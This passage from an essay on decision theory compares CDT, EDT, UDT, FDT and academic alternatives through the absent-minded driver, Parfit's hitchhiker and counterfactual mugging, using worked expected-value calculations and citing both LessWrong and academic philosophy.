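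Imagine 900 trips on this plan. He leaves at the first exit on 300 of them, gets home on 200 and ends up at the motel on 400. He arrives at the first exit 900 times and at the second 600 times, so whenever he arrives at an exit he gives a probability of 0.6 to its being the first. Now he reviews the plan. He assumes that any new *p* he picks will apply at this exit and at any later one, so its value is

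$$0.6\,(4p-3p^2)+0.4\,(4-3p)$$

Keeping *p* at 2/3 gives 1.6, and lowering it to 1/3 gives 1.8, the most he can get, so he rejects the plan. The new plan isn't stable either, because the figure of 0.6 assumed a driver who continues two-thirds of the time. The only stable rule is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth only about 1.19 when evaluated from the bar.

### One exit at a time

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. They hold that a driver reviewing his plan controls only his choice at the exit where he is, whereas the argument for an inconsistency also gives him control over any later exit, though not an earlier one. On their view he takes his behaviour at the other exit as given, even though he knows that he reasons the same way at both.

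Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit, and so gives 0.6 to being at the first. His two options are worth

$$\text{leave: } 0.6\times 0+0.4\times 4=1.6$$

$$\text{continue: } 0.6\left(\tfrac13\times 4+\tfrac23\times 1\right)+0.4\times 1=1.6$$

He can't gain by deviating from the plan at this exit alone, so the plan is an equilibrium between his visits to the two exits. It is the only equilibrium, because if he were more likely than 2/3 to continue at the other exit, he would do better to leave at this one, and if less likely, he would do better to continue.

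Both sides accepted the mathematics. Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved that a best plan always passes this test, and they credited discussions with Aumann and Roger Myerson. But they rejected the claim that it is the only correct way to reason. In their reply to the critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they ask why a driver should believe that changing his action here has no bearing on what he will do later in identical circumstances. Rationalists ask much the same question about a prisoner and her clone.

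The equilibrium also gives the driver no reason to roll the die. Leaving and continuing are both worth 1.6, so he expects to do just as well by turning off as by rolling.

### Counting trips or counting exits

The driver's 0.6 comes from a particular rule for self-locating belief, which is belief about where or when one is. The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep, toss a fair coin, and wake her on Monday. If the coin landed tails, they also wake her on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of Monday. The problem is how likely she should think heads is when she wakes. "Thirders" answer one-third, because over many runs only a third of her awakenings follow heads. "Halfers" answer one-half, because she always knew she would wake up. "Double halfers" still answer one-half after she learns that it is Monday. LessWrong writers usually call the thirders'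 rule the self-indication assumption (SIA).

A thirder on the highway counts arrivals at exits, which gives a 0.6 probability of being at the first exit. A double halfer keeps the probability each trip had in the bar and divides it equally among the exits reached on that trip. Of the 900 trips, 300 reach one exit and 600 reach two, so he gives the first exit a probability of (300 + 300)/900, or 2/3.

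Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, argues that the paradox arises only for thirders. If a double halfer assumes that he will use the same *p* at both exits, each trip is as likely as it was in the bar, so his calculation is 4*p* − 3*p*² again. But that assumption matters as much as the belief. An EDT driver makes it, because his choice here is evidence of his choice at the other exit, while a CDT driver holds the other choice fixed. Combining the two belief rules with the two theories gives four recommended probabilities of continuing:

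| | CDT: the other exit held fixed | EDT: both exits alike |
|---|---|---|
| Thirding | 2/3 | 0.53 |
| Double halving | 0.74 | 2/3 |

Of the four pairs, only CDT with thirding and EDT with halving agree with the best plan. A small increase in *p* changes the plan's value in proportion to the gain at the first exit plus *p* times the gain at the second, because the driver reaches the second only with probability *p*. CDT needs thirding because a thirder gives the two exits these relative weights. An EDT driver already treats his choice as changing what he does at both exits, so if he also gives double weight to trips with two exits, he counts them twice.

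A commenter on LessWrong worked out the figure of 0.53 in 2009 but dismissed it, because a trip past both exits involves two decisions but yields only one payoff. Milano and Perea (2023) defend the figure in *Rational updating at the crossroads*. They combine the three possible destinations with two times, which gives six possibilities. A driver who sees an exit can rule out the one in which he has already turned off at the first exit. After he updates on this, his best choice is about 0.53. They also argue that any other choice exposes him to a series of bets on which he is sure to lose.

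Their rule gives the driver an average payoff of about 1.67 per arrival at an exit, compared with 1.6 on the best plan, but only about 1.28 per trip, compared with 1.33. Bets offered at every exit pay out per arrival, but the driver gets home at most once a night, so the average per trip seems the better guide to driving.

Piccione and Rubinstein used a similar bet against double halving. A coin toss sends the driver down a road with one exit or a road with two, and he always drives past the exits. At each exit, someone offers him a bet that wins him $1.10 if he is on the one-exit road and loses him $1 if he isn't. A double halfer thinks the two roads are equally likely and accepts, so he wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 the other half. But this argument assumes he treats each bet separately. If he follows EDT, he expects to make the same choice at both exits of the two-exit road, so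 he counts the possible loss as $2 and refuses.

Even when the thirder sticks to the best plan, he values the night at 4/3 in the bar and 1.6 at an exit, so at the exit he would turn down an offer he had considered fair an hour earlier. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, accept that absent-mindedness can change probabilities without new information. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) likewise finds the driver's evaluations inconsistent over time, but finds no serious inconsistency in what he should do.

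### Best plans and local equilibria

Briggs showed in "Putting a Value on Beauty" (2010) that, for one class of cases, CDT with thirding and EDT with double halving both agree with the best plan. Jessica Taylor, a researcher in the MIRI tradition, proved a more general result about CDT in the LessWrong post *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*.

Taylor's agent moves through a series of states. In each state she makes an observation and acts, and she remembers nothing of earlier states, so her policy can depend only on what she observes now. She knows how the environment works, the expected number of steps is finite, and a single utility function ranks the final states. ("Cartesian" means that the model separates the agent from her environment, so it has to represent any simulation of her as an explicit copy.)

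UDT selects a policy with the highest expected utility, as judged from the start. Taylor shows that a CDT agent with thirder beliefs, who takes her choices on other occasions as given, will never find a better act than the ones this policy uses. If an alternative were better than some act in the policy, the agent could shift a little probability from that act to the alternative. For a small enough shift, the policy's expected utility would rise roughly in proportion to the gain on each occasion and the expected number of occasions, which contradicts the assumption that the original policy was the best.

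The converse is false, because CDT with thirding can also approve of a plan that isn't the best one. If the driver's payoffs are 2 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 3 for the motel, the best plan is always to continue, which yields 3. But always exiting is also an equilibrium. A driver with that plan is sure that he is at the first exit, and he expects that if he continued just this once, he would turn off at the second and get nothing. CDT with thirding therefore approves of always exiting too, although it yields only 2. Two people can be stuck in the same way when both would gain by switching together but neither would gain by switching alone.

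EDT with double halving avoids this problem, because a driver who supposes he continues here also supposes he continues at the other exit. Caspar Oesterheld showed in a comment on Taylor's post that a best plan also always passes the EDT test. If the agent can make only one observation, as in the driver's case, only best plans pass.

With more than one observation, EDT can also lead agents to settle for a worse outcome than they could get. Suppose one copy of an agent wakes in a red room and another in a blue room, and each can press a button. They share a payoff, which is 3 if both press, 2 if neither does and 0 if only one does. If each assumes the other won't press, neither will press, and they get 2 instead of 3. Because their situations are symmetrical, each copy might instead treat her choice as evidence about the other's, but Oesterheld points out that his result assumes she doesn't,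 and that Vincent Conitzer found a counterexample for agents who do.

In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde et al. 2023), Oesterheld, Conitzer and two co-authors later treated the two pairings as equilibrium concepts in their own right, alternatives to the best plan. That seems right. An agent who already has the best plan can use either pairing to check that she needn't abandon it, but she can't in general use them to find it.

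### Why the driver mattered to UDT

Wei Dai took up the case in a LessWrong post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009), a month after his founding post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which doesn't mention it. He used the driver as an example of a problem that professional decision theorists had made harder than it was.

His solution represents the night as a short program that can call the driver's algorithm up to twice, each time with a fresh random string. The payoff is 0 if the first output is "exit", 4 if the second is, and 1 if neither is. The algorithm searches for the rule with the highest average payoff, which is to return "exit" for a third of the possible strings. It does this without estimating the probability that the driver is at the first exit.

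The absent-minded driver's problem involves no predictor, unlike Newcomb's problem, which can make refusing to update look like a way to please one. The driver's trouble starts when he forms a belief about where he is and uses it in the wrong calculation. Dai wanted one theory for all such conflicts between planning and acting, and he saw this case as useful evidence that updating itself was at fault. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, a later LessWrong post, lists the driver first among the problems that UDT gets right by maximising unconditional expected utility.

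Dai asked why Aumann, Hart and Perry hadn't simply told the driver to remember his plan, or work it out again, at each exit. Their approach was more complicated, and it gave no answer if the driver couldn't randomise, whereas a planner would still choose to continue. Dai guessed that the simple solution had seemed too obvious to publish, or too alien for humans to follow.

But Piccione and Rubinstein had already written that committing to the best plan is "obviously the normative rule of behavior". They were asking how a driver who reasons afresh at an exit can reach the same conclusion, and Dai's solution doesn't explain what such a driver should believe. Dai acknowledged this shortcoming in the comments, where he wrote that UDT works but isn't very satisfying as an account of knowledge, because it never uses the probability of being at the first exit.

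### Who is in the car

On the identification thesis, rationalists and academics differ because they have different agents in mind. Academics writing about the driver openly choose which agent to consider. Piccione and Rubinstein recall a 1957 interpretation by the mathematician John Isbell, in which the "decision maker" is an organisation whose members share the same interests and receive their instructions in advance. Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues that one can and should describe such problems so that no chooser acts twice without knowing it. He models the driver as two agents, each equally likely to come to an exit first.

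Piccione and Rubinstein object that this changes the problem, because one agent could then always leave while the other always continued. The average payoff would be 2, which a single forgetful driver can't achieve. In *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, Halpern and Pass picture players who choose their strategies before the game starts and are committed to them. Piccione and Rubinstein think the standard model leaves the choice of agent open and that decision theory "cannot give sharp answers" here.

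In the original case, much of the apparent dispute is therefore a difference in framing. Suppose the driver cares only about where he spends the night and expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit. UDT recommends rolling the die, and CDT with thirding permits it. Milano and Perea recommend something else, but that is a disagreement among academics.

The agreement depends on all the choosers wanting the same outcome. The driver wants to get home whichever exit he is at. The prisoners in the twin's dilemma each want a short sentence for themselves, so Taylor's theorem doesn't apply to them. If they cared equally about both sentences, CDT would already recommend silence.

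The agent must also be unable to tell which instance she is. Taylor notes that her framework covers Newcomb's problem if the predictor runs a copy of the agent. A CDT agent who thinks she is equally likely to be the copy or the original then has a reason to take one box. If she is the copy, taking one box puts $1,000,000 in the original's box, and if she is the original, it costs her $1,000. One-boxing is better by $499,500 on average, as long as the copy cares about the original's money. If the predictor instead gave her a personality test, she knows she is the original, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes. Taylor also says it is unclear how to extend the result to an agent who simulates her predictor.

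Even when every chooser wants the same thing and none can tell which one he is, the theories can imply different choices. One example is a driver who faces the earlier payoffs of 2, 0 and 3, made no plan in the bar, and expects to turn off at any exit he meets. Under CDT with thirding, he should turn off here. Aumann, Hart and Perry would say that he could coordinate only before setting out, and missed his chance. Under UDT, he should drive on, because he can still follow the plan he should have made, and he will follow it at the next exit too.

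## Parfit's hitchhiker: binding a later self

The absent-minded driver has trouble keeping to his plan because he doesn't know which exit he has reached, whereas the hitchhiker in a case by the philosopher Derek Parfit has trouble because she knows exactly where she is. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a woman is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive and give it to him. He will have no way to make her pay, but he can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether she is lying. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. He drives her to the city, and she is now at the cash machine.

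Many people feel that she should pay, but gratitude and the wish to keep a promise may explain that feeling. So suppose she has neither, wants only to live and to have money, and will never need a lift again.

### Safe in the city

A CDT agent walks away, because the rescue is over and paying would cost her $1,000 and bring her nothing. An EDT agent also walks away. She already knows that she is safe, so paying would be evidence only that she was $1,000 poorer.

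Both agents can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly say that she will pay, and the driver nearly always leaves her there. Of 100 women who would refuse, he rescues one by mistake and leaves 99 to die, for an average loss of $990,000. Of 100 who would pay, he rescues 99, who lose $1,000 each, and wrongly leaves one to die, for an average loss of $10,990.

An FDT agent pays because she compares these two averages. She is choosing the output of her decision function for the input "safe in the city", and the driver's judgement of her depended on that output. As with the termite letter, she doesn't update on what she has observed. If she did, she would count herself safe whichever output she considered, and paying would only lose her money.

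A CDT agent knows the averages too. In the desert, she would value a device that forced her to pay later at $979,010, because it would make the driver believe her. But if she reaches the city without such a device, she sees no reason to act as if she had one.

### Two full boxes and a one-dollar blackmail

Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in box A on seeing both boxes full. When the agent does see both full, CDT and EDT recommend taking both, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000, while FDT recommends leaving the $1,000. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who would leave the $1,000 average $990,010 (the few who find box B empty take the $1,000), and people who would take both average $11,000.

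EDT recommends one box when box B is opaque and two when it is transparent, so an EDT agent can expect to lose by looking. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she would pay for a blindfold. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) recounts a case by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius in which information repeatedly leaves her worse off. The Yankees play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90 per cent chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells her whether she will win it. Whichever she hears, she backs the Red Sox, because that bet wins more if she is going to win and loses less if she is going to lose. Over the ten games she can expect to lose $7, while a CDT agent ignores the predictor, backs the Yankees and can expect to win $7. An EDT agent who could bind herself before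 hearing the predictor would also back the Yankees.

In Schwarz's blackmail case, the victim can avoid ruin by paying one dollar, and FDT recommends refusing. Schwarz adds that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible at predicting how people will react, and that the victim is certain she will never be in such a situation again. Just how reliable he is matters a great deal. Suppose that ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, that the blackmailer threatens only people he expects to pay, and that he misjudges people with probability *e*. Then

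$$\text{average loss of those who would pay: } 1-e$$

$$\text{average loss of those who would refuse: } 1{,}000{,}000\,e$$

Refusing is better only if *e* is below about one in a million. Against a blackmailer who is right 99 per cent of the time, FDT recommends paying the dollar, as CDT does. In the table below, he is wrong one time in ten million.

| Problem | Once she is in the situation | On average, before it begins |
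|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker | Keeping the money is better by $1,000 | Paying is better by $979,010 |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Taking both is better by $1,000 | Leaving $1,000 is better by $979,010 |
| One-dollar blackmail | Paying is better by $999,999 | Refusing is better by about $0.90 |

The blackmail row shows why Schwarz finds FDT's advice there insane, while many people find paying the driver sensible. The hitchhiker makes a small sacrifice for a policy that is much better on average, while the blackmail victim accepts ruin for one that is better by less than a dollar. Schwarz objects that she *is* being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. If the blackmailer were perfect, FDT's verdict on refusing would depend entirely on scenarios in which nobody threatens her and she never refuses anything. But Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

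Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to predictably act as though one had. Binding takes foresight and often money, and an FDT agent gets the benefit without either. They also expect a correct theory to endorse its own use, and CDT does not. Some defenders of CDT, including Joyce and Burgess, accept this and hold that a rational person can be inconsistent over time.

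### A person at a moment

The philosopher Brian Hedden has a general reason for thinking that the woman's earlier plans don't bind her. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, he argues that two time-slices of one person are related, as far as rationality goes, much as two different people are. He claims that the attitudes you ought to have now don't depend directly on your attitudes at other times, and that your beliefs about your own past and future attitudes play the same role in determining what you ought to think as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

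In one of Hedden's arguments, a faulty teleporter destroys a woman's body in New York and creates one exact duplicate in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers can argue about which duplicate, if either, is the original woman. Hedden thinks we can work out what each duplicate ought to believe from her evidence without settling that question. If so, the requirements of rationality don't refer to personal identity, and they can't include a rule such as "keep to what *you* believed yesterday".

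That paper is about belief. When Hedden extends the view to action, he holds that a person's options are the decisions she can make now. The woman in the desert can decide to promise, and the woman in the city can decide to pay, but neither can choose the whole sequence.

DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* applies this to the problems that interest rationalists. It quotes Joe Carlsmith, who says that in the desert he would gladly rig up a bomb to blow off his arm if he later failed to pay, and wonders why he shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni compares this to a case in which the woman's mother, who cares about her daughter's life as much as the daughter does, meets her and the driver in the city. The frail, harmless driver demands that the mother burn $5. However much the mother wanted her daughter to live, she has no reason to burn the money, because her daughter is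 already safe.

DiGiovanni accepts that the woman in the desert should bind her later self if she can, but denies that forming an intention binds her. An intention to go to the gym tends to survive until evening because nothing important has changed, or because the person still wants to be fit. At the cash machine, the woman knows she has been rescued, which she didn't know in the desert, and this removes her only motive for paying.

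Critics of Hedden reply that rationality governs stretches of time as well as moments. Podgorski, in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, argues that the rules of rationality over time apply to processes. Hedden responded in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* (2016) that there may be requirements on processes such as reasoning, as long as they derive from more basic requirements on each moment. A review of Hedden's book *Reasons without Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that nobody could finish a degree without a stable commitment to one course of study. That is true, but a student in her final year usually still wants the degree, and she would lose it by dropping out. The hitchhiker already has everything her plan was for, so one can believe in stable plans for students and still tell her to keep the $1,000.

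### Academics who would pay

Other academic philosophers think an earlier plan, or a good disposition, can make it rational to pay. David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* defends "constrained maximisation". A constrained maximiser keeps a mutually beneficial agreement with someone she expects to keep it too, even when breaking it would benefit her more. The woman benefits from the agreement and the driver has done his part, so she pays. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains, Gauthier's underlying idea is that a rational person deliberates in the way that best serves her concerns. Always picking the best act serves them badly in cases like this one.

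Parfit imagined a robbery to question whether an act is rational just because it follows from a useful way of deliberating. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe, and will probably shoot them all even if he does, to get rid of witnesses. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, and begs the robber to kill the children he loves. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has every reason to flee before the police arrive. Taking the drug was rational, but nobody would call what the man then says and does rational.

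Edward McClennen's "resolute choice" means adopting the plan that looks best at the outset and then carrying it out because you adopted it. A resolute hitchhiker who decided in the desert to pay therefore pays. The usual test of this view is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle of 1983. A billionaire offers you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day. The money arrives in the morning, and you may keep it whether or not you drink. Gauthier and McClennen both say that if you did well to form the plan, you should drink. Many philosophers find that absurd, because by the afternoon you already have the money and drinking would only make you ill.

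Michael Bratman also thinks that plans have rational weight, but he adds that a planner should consider what she will regret when the plan is complete. This gives someone who keeps putting off saving for retirement a reason to start, because she will regret the delay later. It gives a selfish hitchhiker little reason to pay the driver, because she will have nothing to regret once she is home with her $1,000. So philosophers who take plans seriously don't all agree that she should pay.

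Justin Fisher's disposition-based theory doesn't require a plan. It compares the dispositions an agent might have had, and roughly speaking it counts an act as rational if the most beneficial of them would lead to it. A disposition to pay gets the woman out of the desert, so she should pay. Parfit's robbery is a problem for this view as well. The theory also has to say which dispositions to compare. The best one of all would be to look sincere in the desert and keep the money in the city, and Fisher needs a principled reason for leaving it off the list. (The obvious reason is that the driver would see through it, but he does make mistakes.)

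### Meacham's rule and UDT

Christopher Meacham's "cohesive decision theory" comes closest to what LessWrong's writers proposed. He developed it while criticising how Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended the standard theories. They held that a theory is not to blame if it leads to disaster only for people who can't bind themselves.

Their example involves no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one after another over two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 unit to her, and each piece is worth its share of that, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces, she loses 10 units by being expelled from Eden. One more piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one, so she gains by accepting each piece, whatever she does about the others. She accepts them all and ends up 9 units worse off than if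 she had refused them all. If she could bind herself, she would stop after some finite number of pieces.

Meacham replies that Eve with the power to bind herself is in a different situation from Eve without it. Saying that she would be all right in the other situation doesn't excuse a theory that ruins her in this one, especially if some other theory would not. To show that one exists, he gives a rule that picks the act she would have bound herself to:

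$$CoEU(S)=\sum_{w} c_0(w:S)\,u_0(w)$$

*S* is a strategy that assigns an act to every decision problem she could face, and *w* is a possible way for things to be. *c*<sub>0</sub>(*w* : *S*) is her initial credence in *w* on the supposition that she follows *S*, and *u*<sub>0</sub> is her initial utility. She finds the strategy with the highest total and performs the act it assigns to the problem she is in.

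If we write *f* for *S*, *E* for *w* and *M* for *c*<sub>0</sub>, this is almost exactly the UDT formula that McAllister gave for Wei Dai's repaired theory. Dai made the repair in the year Meacham's paper appeared. The paper cites nothing from LessWrong, so the two men seem to have reached the rule independently. Meacham also anticipates several points that rationalists make. His rule needs no willpower, foresight or earlier promise, and it takes account of what the agent has learned, because a strategy can assign different acts to agents with different beliefs. He suggests that "initial credence" could mean the credence an agent ought to have with no evidence, which is close to what UDT's defenders mean by a prior.

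The two theories differ in what the agent supposes. Meacham allows either an evidential or a causal reading of *c*<sub>0</sub>(*w* : *S*). On the evidential reading the hitchhiker pays, because a woman whose strategy is to pay has probably convinced the driver. Meacham notes that this version also recommends taking one box when both are full. The causal version is harder to apply, because the answer depends on what counts as following a strategy. If it means only performing the later acts, they come too late to affect the driver, and she should refuse. If it includes an early event, such as binding herself, that event can convince him, and she should pay. Even then, binding herself wouldn't help against a predictor who had decided before she was born.

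A UDT agent supposes something about her algorithm, while Meacham's theory doesn't refer to algorithms. An evidential cohesive agent, like an updateless EDT agent, might therefore refrain from smoking for fear of having the lesion, a reason no UDT agent would accept. Meacham also sketches a global version, in which a single strategy assigns acts to every possible agent and each does her part, but its formula doesn't require duplicates to act alike. Taken at face value, it allows Twinky, the selfish prisoner with a clone, to give the highest rank to a strategy in which she confesses and her clone stays silent.

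People often ask Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by her initial credences rather than her current ones. He answers that if by "reasonable" they mean having the highest expected utility now, they are assuming that the standard theory is right. If they are asking why we should believe the cohesive theory, he says we should believe it to the extent that its verdicts seem correct.

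He admits that some of them don't. An alcoholic enjoys the company at her local bar but expects that if she goes, she will drink. Suppose she values a sober evening there at 10, an evening of drinking at −100 and staying at home at 0, and is 80 per cent likely to drink if she goes. Going then has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 100 = −78, so EDT recommends staying at home. The cohesive theory recommends going, because it scores each strategy as if she will follow it, and the best strategy is to go and not drink. Meacham concludes only that theories like his deserve more attention, and that some standard theory may still be the best one.

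### Commitment theory

The July 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post recast the rationalists' advice as loyalty to one's past self and proposed calling their project "commitment theory". The post starts with a blackmailer who demands $100 but wouldn't make the threat if he expected a refusal. Everyone agrees that, before he makes his prediction, it would be good to commit to refusing. There are many situations like this, and nobody can list them all in advance. So the post invites readers to make one immediate commitment to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. It calls this "the great commitment".

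Someone who has made such a commitment behaves as an FDT agent would. At the cash machine she thinks that paying is plainly irrational, but she pays anyway because she can't bring herself to betray the earlier self who made the commitment. On this account, decision theory studies which choices are rational, and commitment theory studies how to make our future selves act irrationally in useful ways. The post's author regards Meacham's theory as the closest academic counterpart to this view, but faults it for calling such acts rational.

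A follower of Hedden could accept nearly all of this. DiGiovanni agrees that it might be sensible to talk oneself into an updateless theory beforehand. If the hitchhiker really has bound herself, the dispute about her is a difference in framing, because both sides think it was good for her to become someone who pays, and both expect her to pay.

But the great commitment may be hard to make. In the toxin puzzle, a person who knows she will have no reason to drink the toxin tomorrow may be unable to intend tonight to drink it. DiGiovanni worries that rationalists mistake intentions for commitments, and so lose the benefits they expect. The author answers that people do control their future behaviour by thinking, as when someone resolves to get up early and does. The author says it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep the commitment when her life was at stake.

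The author doesn't believe in the new framing either, and still holds the claim it leaves out. The post states that the framing ultimately fails because nobody can avoid metaphysics, and that LessWrong's own view is much closer to the truth. Anyone who tries to justify the acts themselves, and not just the commitment, will have to say whether a choice can in some sense change the past and whether computations exist apart from the machines that run them.

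### A passenger who promised nothing

Suppose the driver finds the woman unconscious. He reads the diary in her bag and judges that if she woke up safe and learned what had happened, she would pay him $1,000. If he had judged otherwise, he would have left her. She wakes in a city hospital, and a nurse explains all this. She has never promised the driver anything, planned for such a case or made a great commitment.

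| View | She resolved in the desert to pay | She was unconscious |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, EDT, time-slice rationality | Keep the money | Keep the money |
| Constrained maximisation | Pay | Keep it, since there was no agreement |
| Resolute choice | Pay | Keep it, since there was no plan |
| Commitment theory | Pay, if the resolution bound her | Keep it |
| Disposition-based theory | Pay | Pay |
| Cohesive theory (evidential) | Pay | Pay |
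| FDT and UDT | Pay | Pay |

This woman has no reason of loyalty to pay, because she made no earlier commitment. She could make the great commitment in her hospital bed, but she could also exempt this one driver from it. As long as later predictors consider only what she will do from then on, the exemption saves her $1,000 and has no disadvantage for her. Commitment theory therefore supports the rationalists' recommendations only for people who committed themselves in time. DiGiovanni raises a similar difficulty about cases in which no earlier self existed who could have wanted to bind the present one.

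Yudkowsky and Soares would tell her to act as though she had committed herself. Their reason has to be that her choice now settles what the driver found when he judged her, or that she should follow the policy that was best before anyone knew whether he would stop. It can't be that paying will make her predictable, since he has already made his prediction. If she accepts either claim, she has a reason to pay without having made a commitment; otherwise she has none. She wants only to live and to have money, and both sides agree about everything that happened in the desert, yet she should hand over $1,000 according to FDT and keep it according to CDT and EDT. That disagreement is real, but it doesn't divide academics neatly from rationalists, since Fisher's theory and one version of Meacham's also imply that she should pay.

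To be advised to pay, the woman has to choose as if her rescue were still in doubt. Advising the whole woman rather than a moment of her life is not enough to produce that advice. The best life open to her is one in which the driver rescues her and she keeps her money, and that life is still available once she is in the city. Someone planning for her entire life, and aware that the rescue had happened, would tell her to keep the money. Thinking of her as a time-slice is also compatible with some of what is distinctive about FDT. A commenter on DiGiovanni's post describes a "timeslice FDT", which takes one box when box B is opaque, because the prediction depends on the agent's decision procedure, and takes both when the agent can see the million. By the same reasoning, it would keep the driver's $1,000.

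## Counterfactual mugging: judging by the prior

The hitchhiker pays her driver for a rescue that happened, whereas the agent in counterfactual mugging pays for a chance at a prize after learning that she hasn't won it. Gratitude, a bargain or a benefit already received can't be her reason to pay, so the case isolates the rule that an agent should judge her choice by the probabilities she had before observing anything.

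Vladimir Nesov described the case on LessWrong in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tells a woman that it has just tossed a fair coin, that the coin landed tails, and that it would like $100 from her. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay the $100 on tails. She had never heard of this game before, and she will never meet Omega again. (A commenter noted that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported a similar idea in 2007, from an author named Korff.)

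| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

By the probabilities she had before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

$$\tfrac12\times 10{,}000+\tfrac12\times(-100)=4{,}950$$

Given her current probabilities, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so CDT and EDT recommend refusing. UDT and the 2017 FDT formula recommend paying.

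Nesov ruled out two easy reasons for the woman to pay. If she had known about the game beforehand, she could have signed a contract that would cost her $1,000 for refusing, which would make paying $100 cheaper, but she had no chance to do so. Nesov also asks readers to assume that the coin lands tails in nearly every branch of a quantum multiverse, so she can't be paying to benefit luckier versions of herself in other branches.

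Intuitions about the case depend on how one tells it. LessWrong's entry on counterfactual mugging cites Yudkowsky's argument that most people would pay if Omega were a regular part of the environment and often made such offers. But then the woman would have an ordinary reason to become someone who pays, because she could win later rounds. In another version, from a commenter on Nesov's post, a company has two $100 tickets left, one of which wins $10,000. You are not home, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Two readers said that you should pay him back. Others replied that you will go on living near Bob and want to encourage such favours, and that the prize in this story doesn't depend on whether you would have repaid him.

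Another commenter argued directly for paying. Suppose Omega had instead come to tell you that you would have won $10,000 if you were someone who pays on tails. You would then wish you were that kind of person. Before the toss, this visit was as likely as the one in which Omega asks for money, so you should want to be someone who pays, and such a person pays when asked. A defender of CDT will deny, as in Newcomb's problem, that the best disposition to have had determines what you should do now.

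### Updateless agents and sandwiches

The word "updateless" suggests an agent who ignores what she sees. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill makes roughly this objection to Demski's measure of success, which is expected utility according to the prior. He imagines choosing between an avocado sandwich and a hummus sandwich. He used to think he preferred avocado, but he has since tasted both and prefers hummus. MacAskill says that avocado is the best choice by his prior, but that he should obviously eat the hummus.

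Demski answered that UDT also recommends the hummus, because it ranks policies, and a policy can make the choice of sandwich depend on what the agent learns. Suppose the prior gives a 70 per cent chance that MacAskill will turn out to prefer avocado, and that his favourite sandwich is worth 10 to him and the other one 4. Always eating avocado has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. Eating whichever he turns out to prefer is worth 10, so using the evidence is the better policy when judged by the prior.

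Writing both cases as sums shows when an updateless agent and an updating one part company. Let *f(o)* be the act that policy *f* assigns to the observation *o*. With sandwiches, the value of a policy is

$$V(f)=\sum_{o}P(o)\,u(o,f(o))$$

Each term contains the act for just one observation, so the agent can find the best act for "I prefer hummus" without thinking about any other discovery. Updating on that observation drops the other terms and rescales this one, which doesn't change which act is best. With Omega's coin, the value is

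$$V(f)=\tfrac12\,u(\text{heads},f(\text{tails}))+\tfrac12\,u(\text{tails},f(\text{tails}))$$

In counterfactual mugging, the agent's act on tails also affects the heads term of her expected utility, because Omega's payment on heads depends on that act. An agent who updates on tails drops the heads term and counts only the $100 loss. An updateless agent still lets her act depend on what she observes, but she evaluates it using both terms.

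### The case as a one-player game

Demski thinks UDT's aim is clearest in single-player extensive-form games, a standard tool of game theory. Such a game is a tree in which either chance or the player chooses the next branch at each branching point. An information set is a group of points that the player can't tell apart, and a strategy assigns a choice to each information set. UDT picks the strategy with the highest expected utility, calculated from the start of the tree.

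Game theorists often also require subgame optimality, meaning that the strategy must be optimal within every later part of the tree that forms a game of its own. On Demski's account, imposing this requirement yields CDT's recommendations, and dropping it yields UDT's. He credits the model to an earlier LessWrong post, *Extensive-form games as a model of UDT*, and admits that it doesn't cover agents who are unsure about mathematics or games with several players.

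Fitting Nesov's case into a tree takes some care, because the payoffs in a tree depend only on the path that play actually takes. The coin is tossed first, and on tails the woman pays or refuses. On heads she does nothing, but her prize depends on what she would have done on tails. A modeller can solve this by adding a decision point on the heads branch to represent Omega's forecast and putting it in the same information set as the point on tails. Every strategy then prescribes the same choice at both points, and the strategy of paying yields $4,950 on average.

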